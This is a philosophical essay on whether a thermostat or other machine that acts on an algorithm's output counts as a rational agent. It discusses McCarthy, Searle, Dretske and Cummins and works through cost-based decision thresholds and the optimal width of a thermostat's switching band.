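# Whether a machine that interprets an algorithm's output and acts on it is a rational agent

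## The argument from interpretation and the thermostat that tests it

An agent is something that acts. A stone rolling downhill moves, and a calculator showing 1.414 gives an output, but neither acts in quite the way a person opening a window does. Philosophers and computer scientists use "agent" for a system to which one can attribute actions, not just movements or outputs, but they disagree about what a system must have for that attribution to be correct. A rational agent is an agent whose actions suit its goals, given the information it has.

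The disagreement is clearest with algorithms, because an algorithm does so little on its own. A spam classifier takes in an email and returns a number, say 0.93. The email stays where it is until something treats 0.93 as a sign of junk and moves the message to another folder. A person who does this is clearly an agent, and a short argument suggests that a second machine that does it is an agent too.

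### The argument

1. An algorithm only returns outputs, such as a number, a label or a score.
2. An output leads to action only when something interprets it, that is, takes it to mean something that bears on what to do.
3. Interpreting an output is an act of an agent.
4. So a machine that interprets outputs and acts on them is an agent.

The argument concludes only that the machine is an agent. To conclude that it is a rational agent, one must add the premise that its actions suit its goals, which presupposes that it has goals.

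There is a fair case for the argument's opening steps. Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents*, an introduction to agent software, describes a class of programs as functional systems, which take an input x and produce some function f(x) of it, as a compiler does with source code. Somebody then has to use f(x). *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) points out that quantum algorithms likewise rely in practice on users who prepare the inputs and interpret the outputs.

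Still, step 1 is more questionable than it looks. In *Intelligent Agents*, an AI textbook chapter with the same title as Wooldridge's, Russell and Norvig (1995) treat a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent. Its percepts (the things it takes in) are keystrokes, and its action is to display a number. If displaying a number is already an action, the output doesn't need to be interpreted to become one.

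The argument depends mostly on step 3, and on the word "interpret". In a thin sense, a machine interprets a number when it sorts the number into a category and the category triggers a response. Machines do this, but it is hard to see why only an agent could. In a thick sense, to interpret a number is to understand what it is about. Perhaps only agents can do that, but then someone has to show that the machine does. The argument is valid only if "interpret" has the same meaning throughout.

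### How a thermostat works

A thermostat is a good test case because we can inspect all of its workings. It is a controller, a device that compares a measured quantity with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Wooldridge holds that we can view any control system as an agent, and his first example is the thermostat, though he admits the example is overused.

Take a digital thermostat with a set-point, or target, of 20 degrees Celsius. A sensor gives a voltage, and a small routine converts the voltage into a number such as 18.7. That routine is the algorithm of step 1: it returns its number and stops. The rest of the device compares the number with two thresholds, the values at which it switches from one action to the other. Below 19 degrees it turns the heater on, and above 21 it turns the heater off. The gap between the thresholds is the band, and inside the band the device leaves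 the heater as it is. A cold evening might go like this:

| Reading (°C) | Heater before | What the rule requires | Heater after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18.7 | off | below 19, so switch on | on |
| 20.0 | on | inside the band, so no change | on |
| 21.2 | on | above 21, so switch off | off |
| 20.0 | off | inside the band, so no change | off |
| 18.9 | off | below 19, so switch on | on |

The reading of 20.0 occurs twice, once with the heater on and once with it off, so temperature alone doesn't determine what the device does. The device also has to store some information about the past, and one bit recording whether the heater was on at the previous step is enough.

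*Relay Control*, a notebook for a class on control, gives the rule with a margin *d* on either side of the set-point. The heater gets full power at or below the set-point minus *d*, no power at or above the set-point plus *d*, and the same power as before in between. In home heating *d* is typically 0.5 to 1 degree Fahrenheit, so the one-degree Celsius margin in the trace is wider than usual. In an exercise at the end, students try to draw heater power as a unique function of temperature and explain why they can't.

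The band prevents chattering, the rapid switching on and off that would occur if the heater had a single threshold at 20 and the room hovered around that temperature. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, describe the same kind of thermostat with thresholds at 18 and 22 and model it as a machine with two states, "heating" and "cooling". They define a state as an encoding of everything about the past that affects how the system reacts now or later, so for this thermostat one of those two words encodes all of the relevant past. They also mention a design with one threshold and a minimum time for which the heater must stay on or off. That design needs memory too, because it has to track how long ago the heater last switched.

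The table doesn't show why the readings change. The heater warms the room, the warmer room raises the reading, and the higher reading eventually turns the heater off. This is feedback, which FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site of a control textbook, defines as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems in which each influences the other. The loop is closed while the influence runs in a circle and open once something breaks the circle. A heater on a timer runs in open loop because it comes on at six in the morning however warm the room is.

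A narrower definition of feedback has a longer history in arguments about machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) limits the term to negative feedback, in which the margin of error between an object's present state and a goal controls what the object does, and signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot. The paper describes some machines as "intrinsically purposeful", such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A clock doesn't qualify, because its movement is not directed toward a final condition. The paper also says that a machine for tracking a moving light predictively needs a structure adequate for "interpreting the luminous input", so the thin use of "interpret" is more than eighty years old. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow recognized a weakness in their definition of purpose. It counts behaviour as purposeful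 if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and the interpreter here is an observer, not the machine.

None of the four steps requires feedback. The machine that moves junk mail on a score of 0.93 satisfies the argument even though it may never receive any signal about whether the message was junk. A thermostat has a feedback loop, which is more than the argument requires. If that loop is what makes a thermostat look like an agent, then step 4 draws the line between agents and non-agents in the wrong place.

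### A weak and a strong sense of "rational agent"

Whether the thermostat counts as a rational agent depends on the sense of the term. In the weak sense, a rational agent is a system whose responses do well by some standard, given what it has taken in, while in the strong sense it is moved by reasons.

The weak sense is the usual one in AI textbooks. Russell and Norvig count as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands, motors or a heater switch. For every possible sequence of percepts, an ideal rational agent takes the action expected to score highest on a performance measure, given those percepts and its built-in knowledge. Outside observers set the measure, and the agent need not represent it. Lecture slides from the University of Iowa (2018), which follow a later edition of the textbook, list humans,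 robots and thermostats together as agents.

The most basic design in the textbook is the simple reflex agent, which acts on its present percept by fixed condition-action rules. Under one such rule, an automated taxi starts braking if the car in front is braking. One line of the agent's program interprets the input, in the thin sense, by calling a function named INTERPRET-INPUT, which turns the percept into an abstracted description of the current state. A second function finds the first rule whose condition matches that description, and the program returns the rule's action. In a thermostat with a single threshold, INTERPRET-INPUT turns a reading of 18.7 into "too cold". Wooldridge gives the rules such a device would need, which turn the heating on if it is too cold and off if the temperature is OK.

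A thermostat with a band doesn't quite fit this design, because at 20 degrees the current percept doesn't determine the action. Strictly, it is a reflex agent with internal state, the next design up, whose program updates its stored state after every action and every percept. The simple design is enough if the heater's current setting counts as part of the percept. The choice seems to matter little, and Adlam and colleagues give the thermostat as a standard example of a simple reflex agent without discussing the issue.

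More importantly, the weak sense is very broad. Russell and Norvig state that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems, not a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. They count even an ordinary clock as a degenerate agent with no percepts. If its owner flies from California to Australia and the clock fails to reset itself, it is still acting rationally, because it can't detect the move. If a clock can be an agent in the weak sense even though it interprets nothing, then interpretation isn't what makes a thermostat one, and the conclusion in step 4 holds for reasons unrelated to the steps before it.

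Philosophers of action usually use the strong sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard conception explains action through intentional action, which it connects closely with acting for a reason. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, whose work established this view, modelled acting for a reason on a practical syllogism, in which one premise corresponds to the agent's goal and the other to the agent's idea of how to reach it. For example, someone who is cold wants the room at 20 degrees, believes that the heater will get it there, and turns the heater on. An observer can easily write the same syllogism for a thermostat, and its conclusion will match what the device does. But an agent in the strong sense must itself be able to take its beliefs and desires as premises and draw the inference.

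An example in the same entry shows how demanding this requirement is. A person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On one version of the standard conception, this is a single event that is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". It counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one description. When a thermostat closes its switch, it also warms the room and adds to the gas bill. On this view, closing the switch is an action of the thermostat's only if it is intentional under one of those descriptions.

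### Three replies

The argument implies that a thermostat is an agent, and a rational one if it has the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees and does so.

One reply is to accept that the thermostat is a minimal rational agent and that a human being is a vastly more elaborate one. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of an AI textbook, takes roughly this view. It describes the thermostat as an agent with built-in preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, though the thermostat arguably does not know that it has them. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, justifies such descriptions wherever the predictions succeed. An advantage of this reply is that nobody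 has to find the exact point at which agency begins. The worry is that "agent" then covers so many things, including clocks, that calling a machine an agent conveys very little.

Another reply is that the designer did both the interpreting and the deciding. An engineer decided that a number below 19 would count as "too cold" and that "too cold" would switch on the heat, and the device merely carries this out. On this view step 3 is true, and the thermostat falls outside step 4 because it never interprets anything. Russell and Norvig offer some support for this view. They imagine a manufacturer who foresees the trip to Australia and builds in a mechanism that shifts the clock's hands at the right moment. The intelligence, they remark, seems to belong to the designer rather than the clock. They also say of reflex agents in general that the designer has worked out the correct action in advance.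 But the thermostat differs from the clock. The clock would adjust its hands whatever happened around it, while the thermostat responds to a reading that no engineer ever saw. The set-point, too, is often chosen by the person living in the house rather than by the designer.

The last reply is to reject step 3, on the grounds that the thermostat interprets and acts in some thin sense of both words, but this doesn't amount to agency. According to Adlam and colleagues, an agent must also be able to build a world-model (an internal representation of the world and its own place in it), use the model to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is.

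Their illustration is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet counts −10 and exercise counts +5. Walking is therefore worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. If the bus has a higher expected utility, taking it is the rational choice. A thermostat at 18.7 degrees does nothing like this calculation, because it has no estimate of what would happen to the room if the heater stayed off.

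Adlam and colleagues are concerned with the kind of agency that people show in everyday deliberation, though they don't claim that theirs is the only legitimate concept of agency. They set thermostats aside as "agent-like" in a broad and metaphorical sense. But a requirement strict enough to exclude thermostats may also exclude some simple living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a parallel objection to the standard theory of agency, which explains action by beliefs, desires and intentions. The objection is that some organisms seem capable of genuine agency without having mental representations.

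## Whether a device interprets the signal it reads

The argument from interpretation works only if "interpret" keeps one meaning throughout. Most of the dispute about thermostats involves meanings between the thin and thick senses of the word, so it helps to name three senses separately.

A device *responds* to a signal if the signal varies with something in the world and drives what the device does. A device *represents* the world if it has a state with content, meaning the state is true if the world is a certain way and false if it isn't. Someone *judges* a result by working out what it means for some purpose, while staying ready to revise that view. For example, a nurse judges a thermometer reading of 39.5 degrees by remembering that the patient has just finished a cup of tea and deciding to measure again in ten minutes.

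Step 3 of the argument was that interpreting an output is an act of an agent. If interpreting is only responding, step 3 looks false, since a mousetrap responds to the touch of a mouse and few people would call it an agent for that. If interpreting is judging, step 3 is plausible, but step 2 fails, because a thermostat's reading leads to heating although nothing judges the reading at the time. If interpreting is representing, step 3 still needs some revision, because a representation is strictly a state and not an act. A defender could revise it to say that anything that acts on states that can be true or false is an agent. A thermostat clearly responds, so the question is whether it also represents.

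McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), a short reply to the philosopher John Searle, contains a good test of whether a device interprets the signal it reads. A thermostat turns a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. The room is at 17 degrees, but someone holds a candle under the sensor and warms the air there to 25. The thermostat turns the heater off, and the room gets colder. Is the thermostat mistaken about the room, or has it only failed its owner, as a kettle with a broken element does?

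### McCarthy's three beliefs

McCarthy answers that the thermostat is mistaken because it has a false belief. In his 1979 paper on ascribing mental qualities, he tries to make such claims precise, starting with a predicate B(s, p), where s is a state of the machine and p is a sentence. B(s, p) holds if the machine counts as believing p when it is in state s. The person describing the machine chooses the language of the sentences for convenience, and nothing inside the machine has to resemble a sentence.

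Anyone can write down a belief predicate for a single machine of known construction by listing its states and assigning sentences to them. McCarthy thought no general definition of this kind could cover every machine in every environment, so he set conditions on the predicates themselves. In his notation, β(W, M, B) means that B is a good notion of belief for machine M in world W. He calls this a second-order definition because it tests predicates rather than states. "Good" means that the ascribed beliefs agree with our ideas of what M would believe, even if those beliefs are false.

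His example is a thermostat with a margin of one degree on either side of the set-point. The simplest predicate gives it three possible beliefs, "The room is too cold", "The room is too hot" and "The room is OK", and McCarthy adds one goal, that the room should be OK. The device has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. (It doesn't need one, since "OK" goes with leaving the heat as it is.) His conditions apply to it as follows:

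| A good ascription of beliefs should | The thermostat |
| --- | --- |
| include obvious consequences of the beliefs | does no reasoning, so there is little to include |
| change reasonably as the machine's state changes | gets its beliefs from observation |
| be as consistent as possible | has beliefs that don't conflict |
| make the machine do what it believes will achieve its goals | heats when "too cold", stops when "too hot" |
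| fit what the machine communicates | sends only commands to the furnace |
| include beliefs about its own beliefs, where needed | has none |
| use as few beliefs as will do the job | has three |

The thermostat meets these conditions, though it meets several mainly by doing very little. The last condition does rule out beliefs for stones, which don't change or behave. A device's complexity doesn't determine whether it can be said to have beliefs. McCarthy notes that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

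McCarthy's claim about thermostats is more modest than its reputation. He considers an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. In his view, it may never be logically required, even for people. He calls beliefs legitimate for thermostats but unnecessary for studying them, since we understand how they work without mentioning belief, and he admits that he defends the ascription partly as a provocation. He does see a small benefit in the three beliefs staying the same across thermostats that measure and represent temperature by quite different mechanisms.

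Ascribing beliefs to thermostats is more useful when something breaks. McCarthy's house had separate thermostats for each floor and another for the central hot water. It was once too hot upstairs because a valve was stuck, so a controller tried to turn off the flow of hot water and couldn't. The cause could instead have been a false belief, either the upstairs thermostat's that it was cold upstairs or the furnace thermostat's that the water was too cold. The language of belief distinguishes a wrong reading from a failed attempt, and the two need different repairs. McCarthy doesn't ascribe to the system any knowledge that it couldn't turn off the water. He says a more advanced system would know whether its attempts had succeeded, and would report failures and adapt to them.

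McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. Its state still varies with the temperature, but that state has no effect, so the thermostat no longer responds in the sense defined above. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it. He justifies this on the grounds that we may distinguish, in our language, between a broken temperature control system and a certain collection of parts. That seems fair, but whether a collection of parts is a broken control system depends on what the parts are for, which people decided.

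McCarthy holds that a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without understanding the concept of "too cold". In his view, the internal structure of that sentence is part of our language and not of the device's. A person who believes that the room is too cold can also think that the soup is too cold, or that the room is too dark, whereas a thermostat has a single state that we describe with several words.

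McCarthy thinks it perfectly proper to tell a child that the candle's flame will fool the thermostat into thinking the room is too hot. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) cites the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned buyers not to put its control on a radiator, where it would "think" the entire room was hot and leave the bed too cold. McCarthy comments that the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks.

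McCarthy's conditions don't settle whether the thermostat's beliefs are about the room or about the air at its sensor. Replacing "the room" with "the air at the sensor" throughout his three sentences and his goal produces a new predicate that uses the same number of beliefs, changes at the same moments and accounts for the same behaviour. In the candle case, however, the new predicate gives the thermostat a true belief, because the air at the sensor really is too hot. McCarthy compares finding a good predicate to solving a cryptogram, where two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. A thermostat with only three states is like a very short text. He also suggests that a system believes p only if every reasonably good predicate ascribes that belief to it. By that standard, if both predicates are reasonably good, the thermostat has no belief about the room.

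McCarthy could reply that the version about the room is more useful to the owner, who wants to know why the house is cold. That is true, but then the owner's interests partly determine what the thermostat believes, which is close to what Searle objected to.

### Searle on borrowed meaning

Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy named the three listed in his paper. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage in which Searle tells this story and calls it his favourite in the literature of exaggerated claims about computers.

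Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, concludes that the thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", is not a candidate for having real beliefs. He says such beliefs would need content, conditions of satisfaction (how the world has to be for the belief to be true), and a direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match a desire. It would also have to be possible for them to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious.

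He says he is asserting this, not arguing for it. He thinks the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. This won't persuade anyone who doubts the starting point. His list is also uneven. It would be strange to deny that something has a belief because it can't be nervous, whereas content and conditions of satisfaction matter more, but McCarthy thinks a thermostat's states have both.

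Searle has a more helpful explanation of why people talk this way. Our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally say that the thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but this is only a metaphor. He says that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. Meaning that a signal has only because a person gave it is usually called derived meaning. The ink on a map has derived meaning, and on Searle's view so does the number 18.7 in a thermostat.

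Searle argues for this with the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English, matches incoming Chinese symbols by their shapes, and passes out other symbols as the rules require. The answers look to readers outside like a native speaker's, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle infers that following a program isn't enough for understanding, because a computer has nothing that the person lacks.

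Unlike this room, a thermostat has a sensor and a switch as well as symbols. Searle considers a similar case, in which the person is inside a robot with a camera and motors. The person doesn't know that some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the robot's arms. A thermostat could work the same way. Someone in a windowless booth could receive slips of paper and pull a lever up for one kind of mark and down for another, keeping a distant house near 20 degrees without knowing that the task has anything to do with temperature.

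On this view, the candle doesn't cause the thermostat to make a mistake. The thermostat fails to track the room's temperature, which its owner relies on it to do, but only the owner can be wrong about the temperature.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy replies that Searle misunderstood him. Searle had taken McCarthy's view to imply that telephones, adding machines and light switches have beliefs, so that "the mind is everywhere". But the sentence Searle quotes is about most machines capable of solving problems, a narrower class. McCarthy adds that ascribing belief to a system is useful only where it is the best way to express what somebody knows about the system, and where the beliefs satisfy conditions like his. He compares thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need numbers if no set had more than one member, but a number system should still include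 0 and 1.

This is a good answer to the objection that beliefs would be everywhere, but it doesn't really answer the objection that the meaning is derived, because the best way to express what *somebody knows* depends on that person.

McCarthy has a better reply to the Chinese room itself. He distinguishes the person from the process the person carries out, and holds that the process might understand Chinese, if it met certain other conditions, even though the person doesn't. Searle had already answered a version of this. If the person memorises the rules and does everything in their head, he says, there is nothing in the system that isn't in the person, and the person still understands nothing. McCarthy thinks the distinction survives even then, because one body can run two processes. The same distinction applies to the booth. Its occupant has no beliefs about the house, but nobody had proposed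 that the occupant did. The booth shows that a part can be ignorant of what the whole is doing, which leaves open whether the whole represents anything.

In later work Searle tied meaning closely to consciousness, which would presumably rule out thermostats as interpreters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his original argument doesn't directly support that link. Someone who rejects the link could hold that running a program creates understanding without necessarily creating consciousness.

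### Dretske on when meaning explains behaviour

Another way to answer Searle is to find meaning that no person supplied. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought such meaning was common. The course notes *Robot Intentionality IV* present his example of a cheap compass. The Earth's magnetic field makes the needle point to magnetic north, so in a thin sense the needle is about magnetic north, whether or not anyone looks at it. If Dretske is right, the signal from a thermostat's sensor is about temperature in the same way, and its meaning does not depend on the owner.

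This kind of meaning can't be false. A compass beside a strong magnet points along the magnet's field, and so correctly indicates what is acting on it. Similarly, a sensor over a candle indicates 25 degrees in air that is at 25 degrees. But someone who sees a cow at dusk may falsely believe that there is a horse in the field. To account for error, Dretske added the idea of a function. A state misrepresents if it has the function of indicating one thing and something else sets it off. He wanted some of these functions to be natural, which means that they don't depend on how we read the indicator.

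He also saw that a state could have meaning without that meaning affecting what the state causes. A vending machine accepts a coin because of its size, shape and weight, not its value, so it will also accept a worthless slug with the same properties. Perhaps the meaning of a belief likewise has no effect, and only the physical state of the brain moves the body. The worry applies directly to the thermostat, where a voltage operates the switch regardless of what the voltage represents.

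Dretske's solution, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), is to separate two questions. One is what triggered a movement on a particular occasion, and the answer is always some physical event. The other is why that kind of event came to cause that kind of movement. Suppose a bird eats a foul-tasting butterfly and avoids butterflies with the same markings from then on. A state in its brain indicates those markings, and learning has connected the state to avoidance *because* of what it indicates. If the state had indicated something harmless, the connection wouldn't have formed. The state's meaning therefore helps answer the second question, and so helps explain what the bird does.

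A thermostat's sensor also controls the heater because of what it indicates, but an engineer connected the two, knowing what the sensor indicates and wanting a warm room. What the sensor indicates explains the device's behaviour only through the engineer's beliefs and wishes, so the thermostat has no reason of its own for turning on the heat. When the candle warms the sensor, the thermostat does misrepresent the room, but only by the standard of the job people gave the sensor, which is to indicate the room's temperature.

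I think this account has an awkward result that is hard to avoid. Two thermostats could be physically identical even though an engineer wired one and the other was wired by trial and error, keeping whatever steadied the temperature. They would react to the candle in the same way, yet only in the second would the meaning of the signal explain the behaviour without help from a designer. Dretske's defenders can accept this, because the difference lies in how the connection came about, and identical objects can have different histories.

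### An adding machine and its observer

Robert Cummins's *Interpretational Semantics* looks for meaning in the pattern of what a device does now and leaves its history out. His main example is an adding machine. Addition takes a pair of numbers to their sum, but numbers aren't physical things, so no machine can operate on them directly. What the machine does physically is take a sequence of button presses to a display. Call this physical function g. The machine adds if there is an interpretation I, a mapping from presses and displays to numbers, such that

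g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

For example, when someone presses clear, 2, plus, 3 and equals, the display shows a 5. The mapping takes the presses to the pair (2, 3) and the display to the number five, their sum. If the same mapping works for other sums, the machine is an adder. Cummins draws this as London's Tower Bridge, with addition as the upper span, the physical function as the lower span, and the interpretation as the towers that connect them.

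The symbols printed on the machine don't determine what its states mean. Suppose someone has crossed the display wires so that 5 and 7 change places, and the display shows 7 for 2 plus 3. Read in the ordinary way, the machine gets the sum wrong, but if we read 7 as five and 5 as seven, it gets every sum right. Cummins holds that the second reading gives the display's meaning in the system. He argues that we could hardly call a display scrambled unless its states had a meaning of their own that the printed symbols failed to match.

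An observer's interpretation can make a device that merely changes state count as computing something. Cummins imagines archaeologists who dig up an adding machine and can make it go by turning a handle, but can't use it until they find the interpretation under which its changes are sums. The observer can't choose just any interpretation, though, because most fail. For example, a programmer may intend a piece of data to represent an opponent's hand at bridge, but if the program doesn't work properly, the data doesn't represent the hand.

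Searle gives the observer a much larger role. As Preston reconstructs his later argument, computation is defined in terms of syntax, the formal arrangement of symbols, and syntax depends on an observer rather than on physics. Computation therefore depends on an observer too, so it can't be enough to give a state content of its own. Searle had already remarked in 1980 that nothing prevents people from treating what enters and leaves his digestive organs as information. Cummins, by contrast, requires only that a suitable mapping exists, whether or not anyone has found it. That is an advantage if we want facts about meaning that don't depend on an observer, but it gives the thermostat less than a belief, since Cummins himself warns that representation in this sense is very different from the content of thoughts.

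His account handles faulty sensors rather well. Suppose a sensor always reads two degrees too high, so that a room at 18.7 gives a reading of 20.7. The owner will get a room colder than the dial setting, but subtracting two from the reading always gives the room's temperature, so the signal still represents the room and only the label is wrong. The candle causes a worse problem, because the reading may stay near 25 while the room falls from 17 to 15, and no fixed correction will recover the room's temperature. The reading still accurately follows the temperature of the air at the sensor.

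According to Cummins, a model represents better or worse relative to a target, and asking which target it *really* represents is a misunderstanding. The same pattern in a thermostat could be a bad representation of the room and a good one of the air at the sensor. We can't conclude from the pattern alone that the thermostat is mistaken about the room, because someone first has to specify that the room is the target.

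The thermostat may also be an unusually tricky example. The lecture notes *The Computational Claim on Mind* (1984) treat it as a borderline case of a device we understand by interpreting it. We understand how it works physically so clearly that we can switch between the physical explanation and the interpretation at will, and we readily drop the interpretation when challenged. This is harder with a calculator, because the best explanation of what it does is about numbers.

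### What a richer device would add

For a thermostat with one sensor, the candle example seems to show more clearly that the device fails its owner than that it makes a mistake. We can call this a mistake only if we add that the sensor is meant to indicate the room's temperature, and the people who made and installed it gave it that purpose. The device therefore represents the room only in a borrowed sense, which is weaker than the repaired version of step 3 needs.

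This verdict partly depends on how simple the device is. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy imagines a climate controller that knows which temperature and humidity each member of a family prefers, detects who is in the room, and works out a compromise. Someone who finds the room uncomfortable might suppose that a valve is stuck, that the controller ranks Grandpa higher, that it has mistaken them for Grandpa, or that it has forgotten what they like. Each guess suggests a different remedy. Fewer interpretations fit this more complex behaviour, so it is much harder to redescribe the controller's states as being only about its sensors. If a voice, a footstep and a favourite chair can all put it into the same state, "Grandpa is in the room" describes what these signals have in common, and no description of a single sensor does.

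None of this amounts to judging. A designer could add a second sensor across the room and a rule to ignore the first whenever the two disagree by more than five degrees. One candle would then no longer fool the thermostat, but two still could. People can be fooled too, but unlike the thermostat, a person who discovers the trick can decide that the rule was a poor one for keeping a room warm. In McCarthy's story, the company's psychologists weight the family's preferences by social rank, which the controller works out from how loudly people speak. The controller might correct a false belief about who is in the room, but it cannot judge whether the loudest person should get to choose the temperature.

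## What a threshold encodes, and in what sense following it is rational

The weights in McCarthy's climate controller encode a decision about whose comfort matters most. An engineer who sets a threshold likewise judges, knowingly or not, how bad each possible mistake would be. In simple cases, we can work out exactly what that judgment is.

The argument from interpretation still lacks the premise that the machine's actions suit its goals. If a simple machine has goals at all, its thresholds seem the natural place to look for them.

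### Acting on a probability

Suppose an algorithm forecasts the probability p that the pipes in an empty house will freeze and burst tonight, and a device uses the forecast to decide whether to run the heating. Heating uses 1 unit of fuel whatever the weather and always prevents a burst. A burst costs as much as 10 units of fuel.

The device can go wrong in two ways. If it heats on a night when the pipes would have been fine, it spends C1 = 1 unit more than it needed to. If it leaves the heating off and the pipes burst, the owner pays 10 units when heating would have cost 1, so this mistake costs C2 = 9 units. Heating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving the heating off is a mistake with probability p. Heating therefore has the lower expected cost when

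(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2.

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the device should heat when

p > C1/(C1 + C2).

If heating unnecessarily has a loss of 1 and failing to heat when needed has a loss of 9, the threshold is 0.1. At a forecast of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for heating and 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 for leaving the heat off, so the device should heat.

If the same device were in a garden shed where a burst would cost only 2 units, both mistakes would cost 1 unit and the threshold would rise to 0.5. On a forecast of 0.3, the device should then leave the heating off. The two devices would act differently on the same data without either being wrong about the weather.

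The general form of this threshold comes from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In the notation of Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, it is

c = (C10 − C00)/(C10 + C01 − C00 − C11),

where the first digit records whether one acted and the second whether acting was correct. For the house, C10 and C11 are both 1 (the fuel), C01 is 10 and C00 is 0, which gives 0.1 again. The formula assumes that each mistake costs more than the correct decision would have. If a burst cost less than the fuel, heating would never be worth it and the device wouldn't need a forecast.

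People can easily get the costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Someone who puts 1 for the fuel and 10 for the burst into C1/(C1 + C2) gets a threshold of 1/11, which is wrong because heating uses fuel on freezing nights too. Elkan found a similar mistake in a dataset on bank loans. The dataset's cost table lists different costs for refusing a loan depending on whether the customer would have repaid, though the bank's cash flow is the same either way.

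The best action can be one that would be wrong in the more probable case. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $10 payment only above about 40%. A single threshold for all payments would therefore be wrong for at least one of these amounts.

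A threshold on a probability encodes only the ratio of how bad the two possible errors are. Making both errors twice as bad, or measuring them in different units, leaves the threshold unchanged. Suppose a spam classifier gives an email a score of 0.93. If losing a real message is nine times as bad as seeing a junk one, the threshold is 0.9 and the email should go to the junk folder. If losing a real message is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99 and the email should stay in the inbox.

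We can work out even the ratio from the threshold only if the score is a true probability. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5 and treating both mistakes as equally bad. But an engineer can get the effect of a 0.1 threshold while leaving the threshold at 0.5, by removing eight of every nine burst-free nights from the training data. The odds of a burst in the remaining data are nine times higher, so a night with a real probability of 0.1 now gets a score of 0.5. Someone who opened this device and found a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

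### The width of a thermostat's band

A thermostat compares temperatures, not probabilities, with its thresholds, and it makes no allowance for error in its reading. The width of the band between them, w, determines a different trade-off, between wear on the heater and discomfort in the room. For the earlier thermostat, with thresholds at 19 and 21 degrees, w is 2 degrees. In this example, the room warms by 4 degrees an hour with the heater on and cools by 1 degree an hour with it off.

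The temperature takes w/4 hours to rise through a w-degree band and w hours to fall back. A full cycle therefore lasts 1.25w hours, or two and a half hours for a two-degree band. If each cycle costs K in wear, the hourly cost of switching is K/(1.25w). By this measure alone, a wider band is always better.

Suppose also that an hour of discomfort costs c times the square of the deviation from 20 degrees, so an hour at two degrees off costs 4c. Since the temperature rises at one steady speed and falls at another, it spends equal time at every point in the band over a full cycle. The average squared deviation is therefore the average of x² for deviations x from −w/2 to w/2, which is the integral, w³/12, divided by the width w, or w²/12.

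The total cost per hour is then

K/(1.25w) + c·w²/12.

Fuel doesn't appear in it, because the heater is on for a fifth of the time however wide the band is. To find the lowest point, set the slope of the total to zero:

−K/(1.25w²) + c·w/6 = 0, so w³ = 6K/(1.25c) = 4.8K/c.

At the best width, widening the band very slightly would save exactly as much in wear as it would add in discomfort. A band of two degrees has w³ = 8, which makes it the best choice when K is about 1.67c. It suits someone for whom one more on-off cycle is as bad as an hour and forty minutes at one degree off target. For that person, different bands compare as follows:

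| Band (°C) | Wear per hour | Discomfort per hour | Total per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.33c | 0.08c | 1.42c |
| 2 | 0.67c | 0.33c | 1.00c |
| 3 | 0.44c | 0.75c | 1.19c |
| 4 | 0.33c | 1.33c | 1.67c |

Because the formula contains a cube, people who disagree a lot about costs should choose fairly similar bands. Someone who cares twice as much about wear should widen the band by only 26%. A one-degree band is best when K is about 0.21c, an eighth of the value for a two-degree band.

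The best band also depends on the weather. On a milder night, the same room might warm by 4.5 degrees an hour and cool by half a degree an hour, which would make the best band about 1.65 degrees. A thermostat with a band fixed at 2 degrees then costs about 4% more than necessary. This seems excusable, since the thermostat has no outdoor sensor and can't adjust its band.

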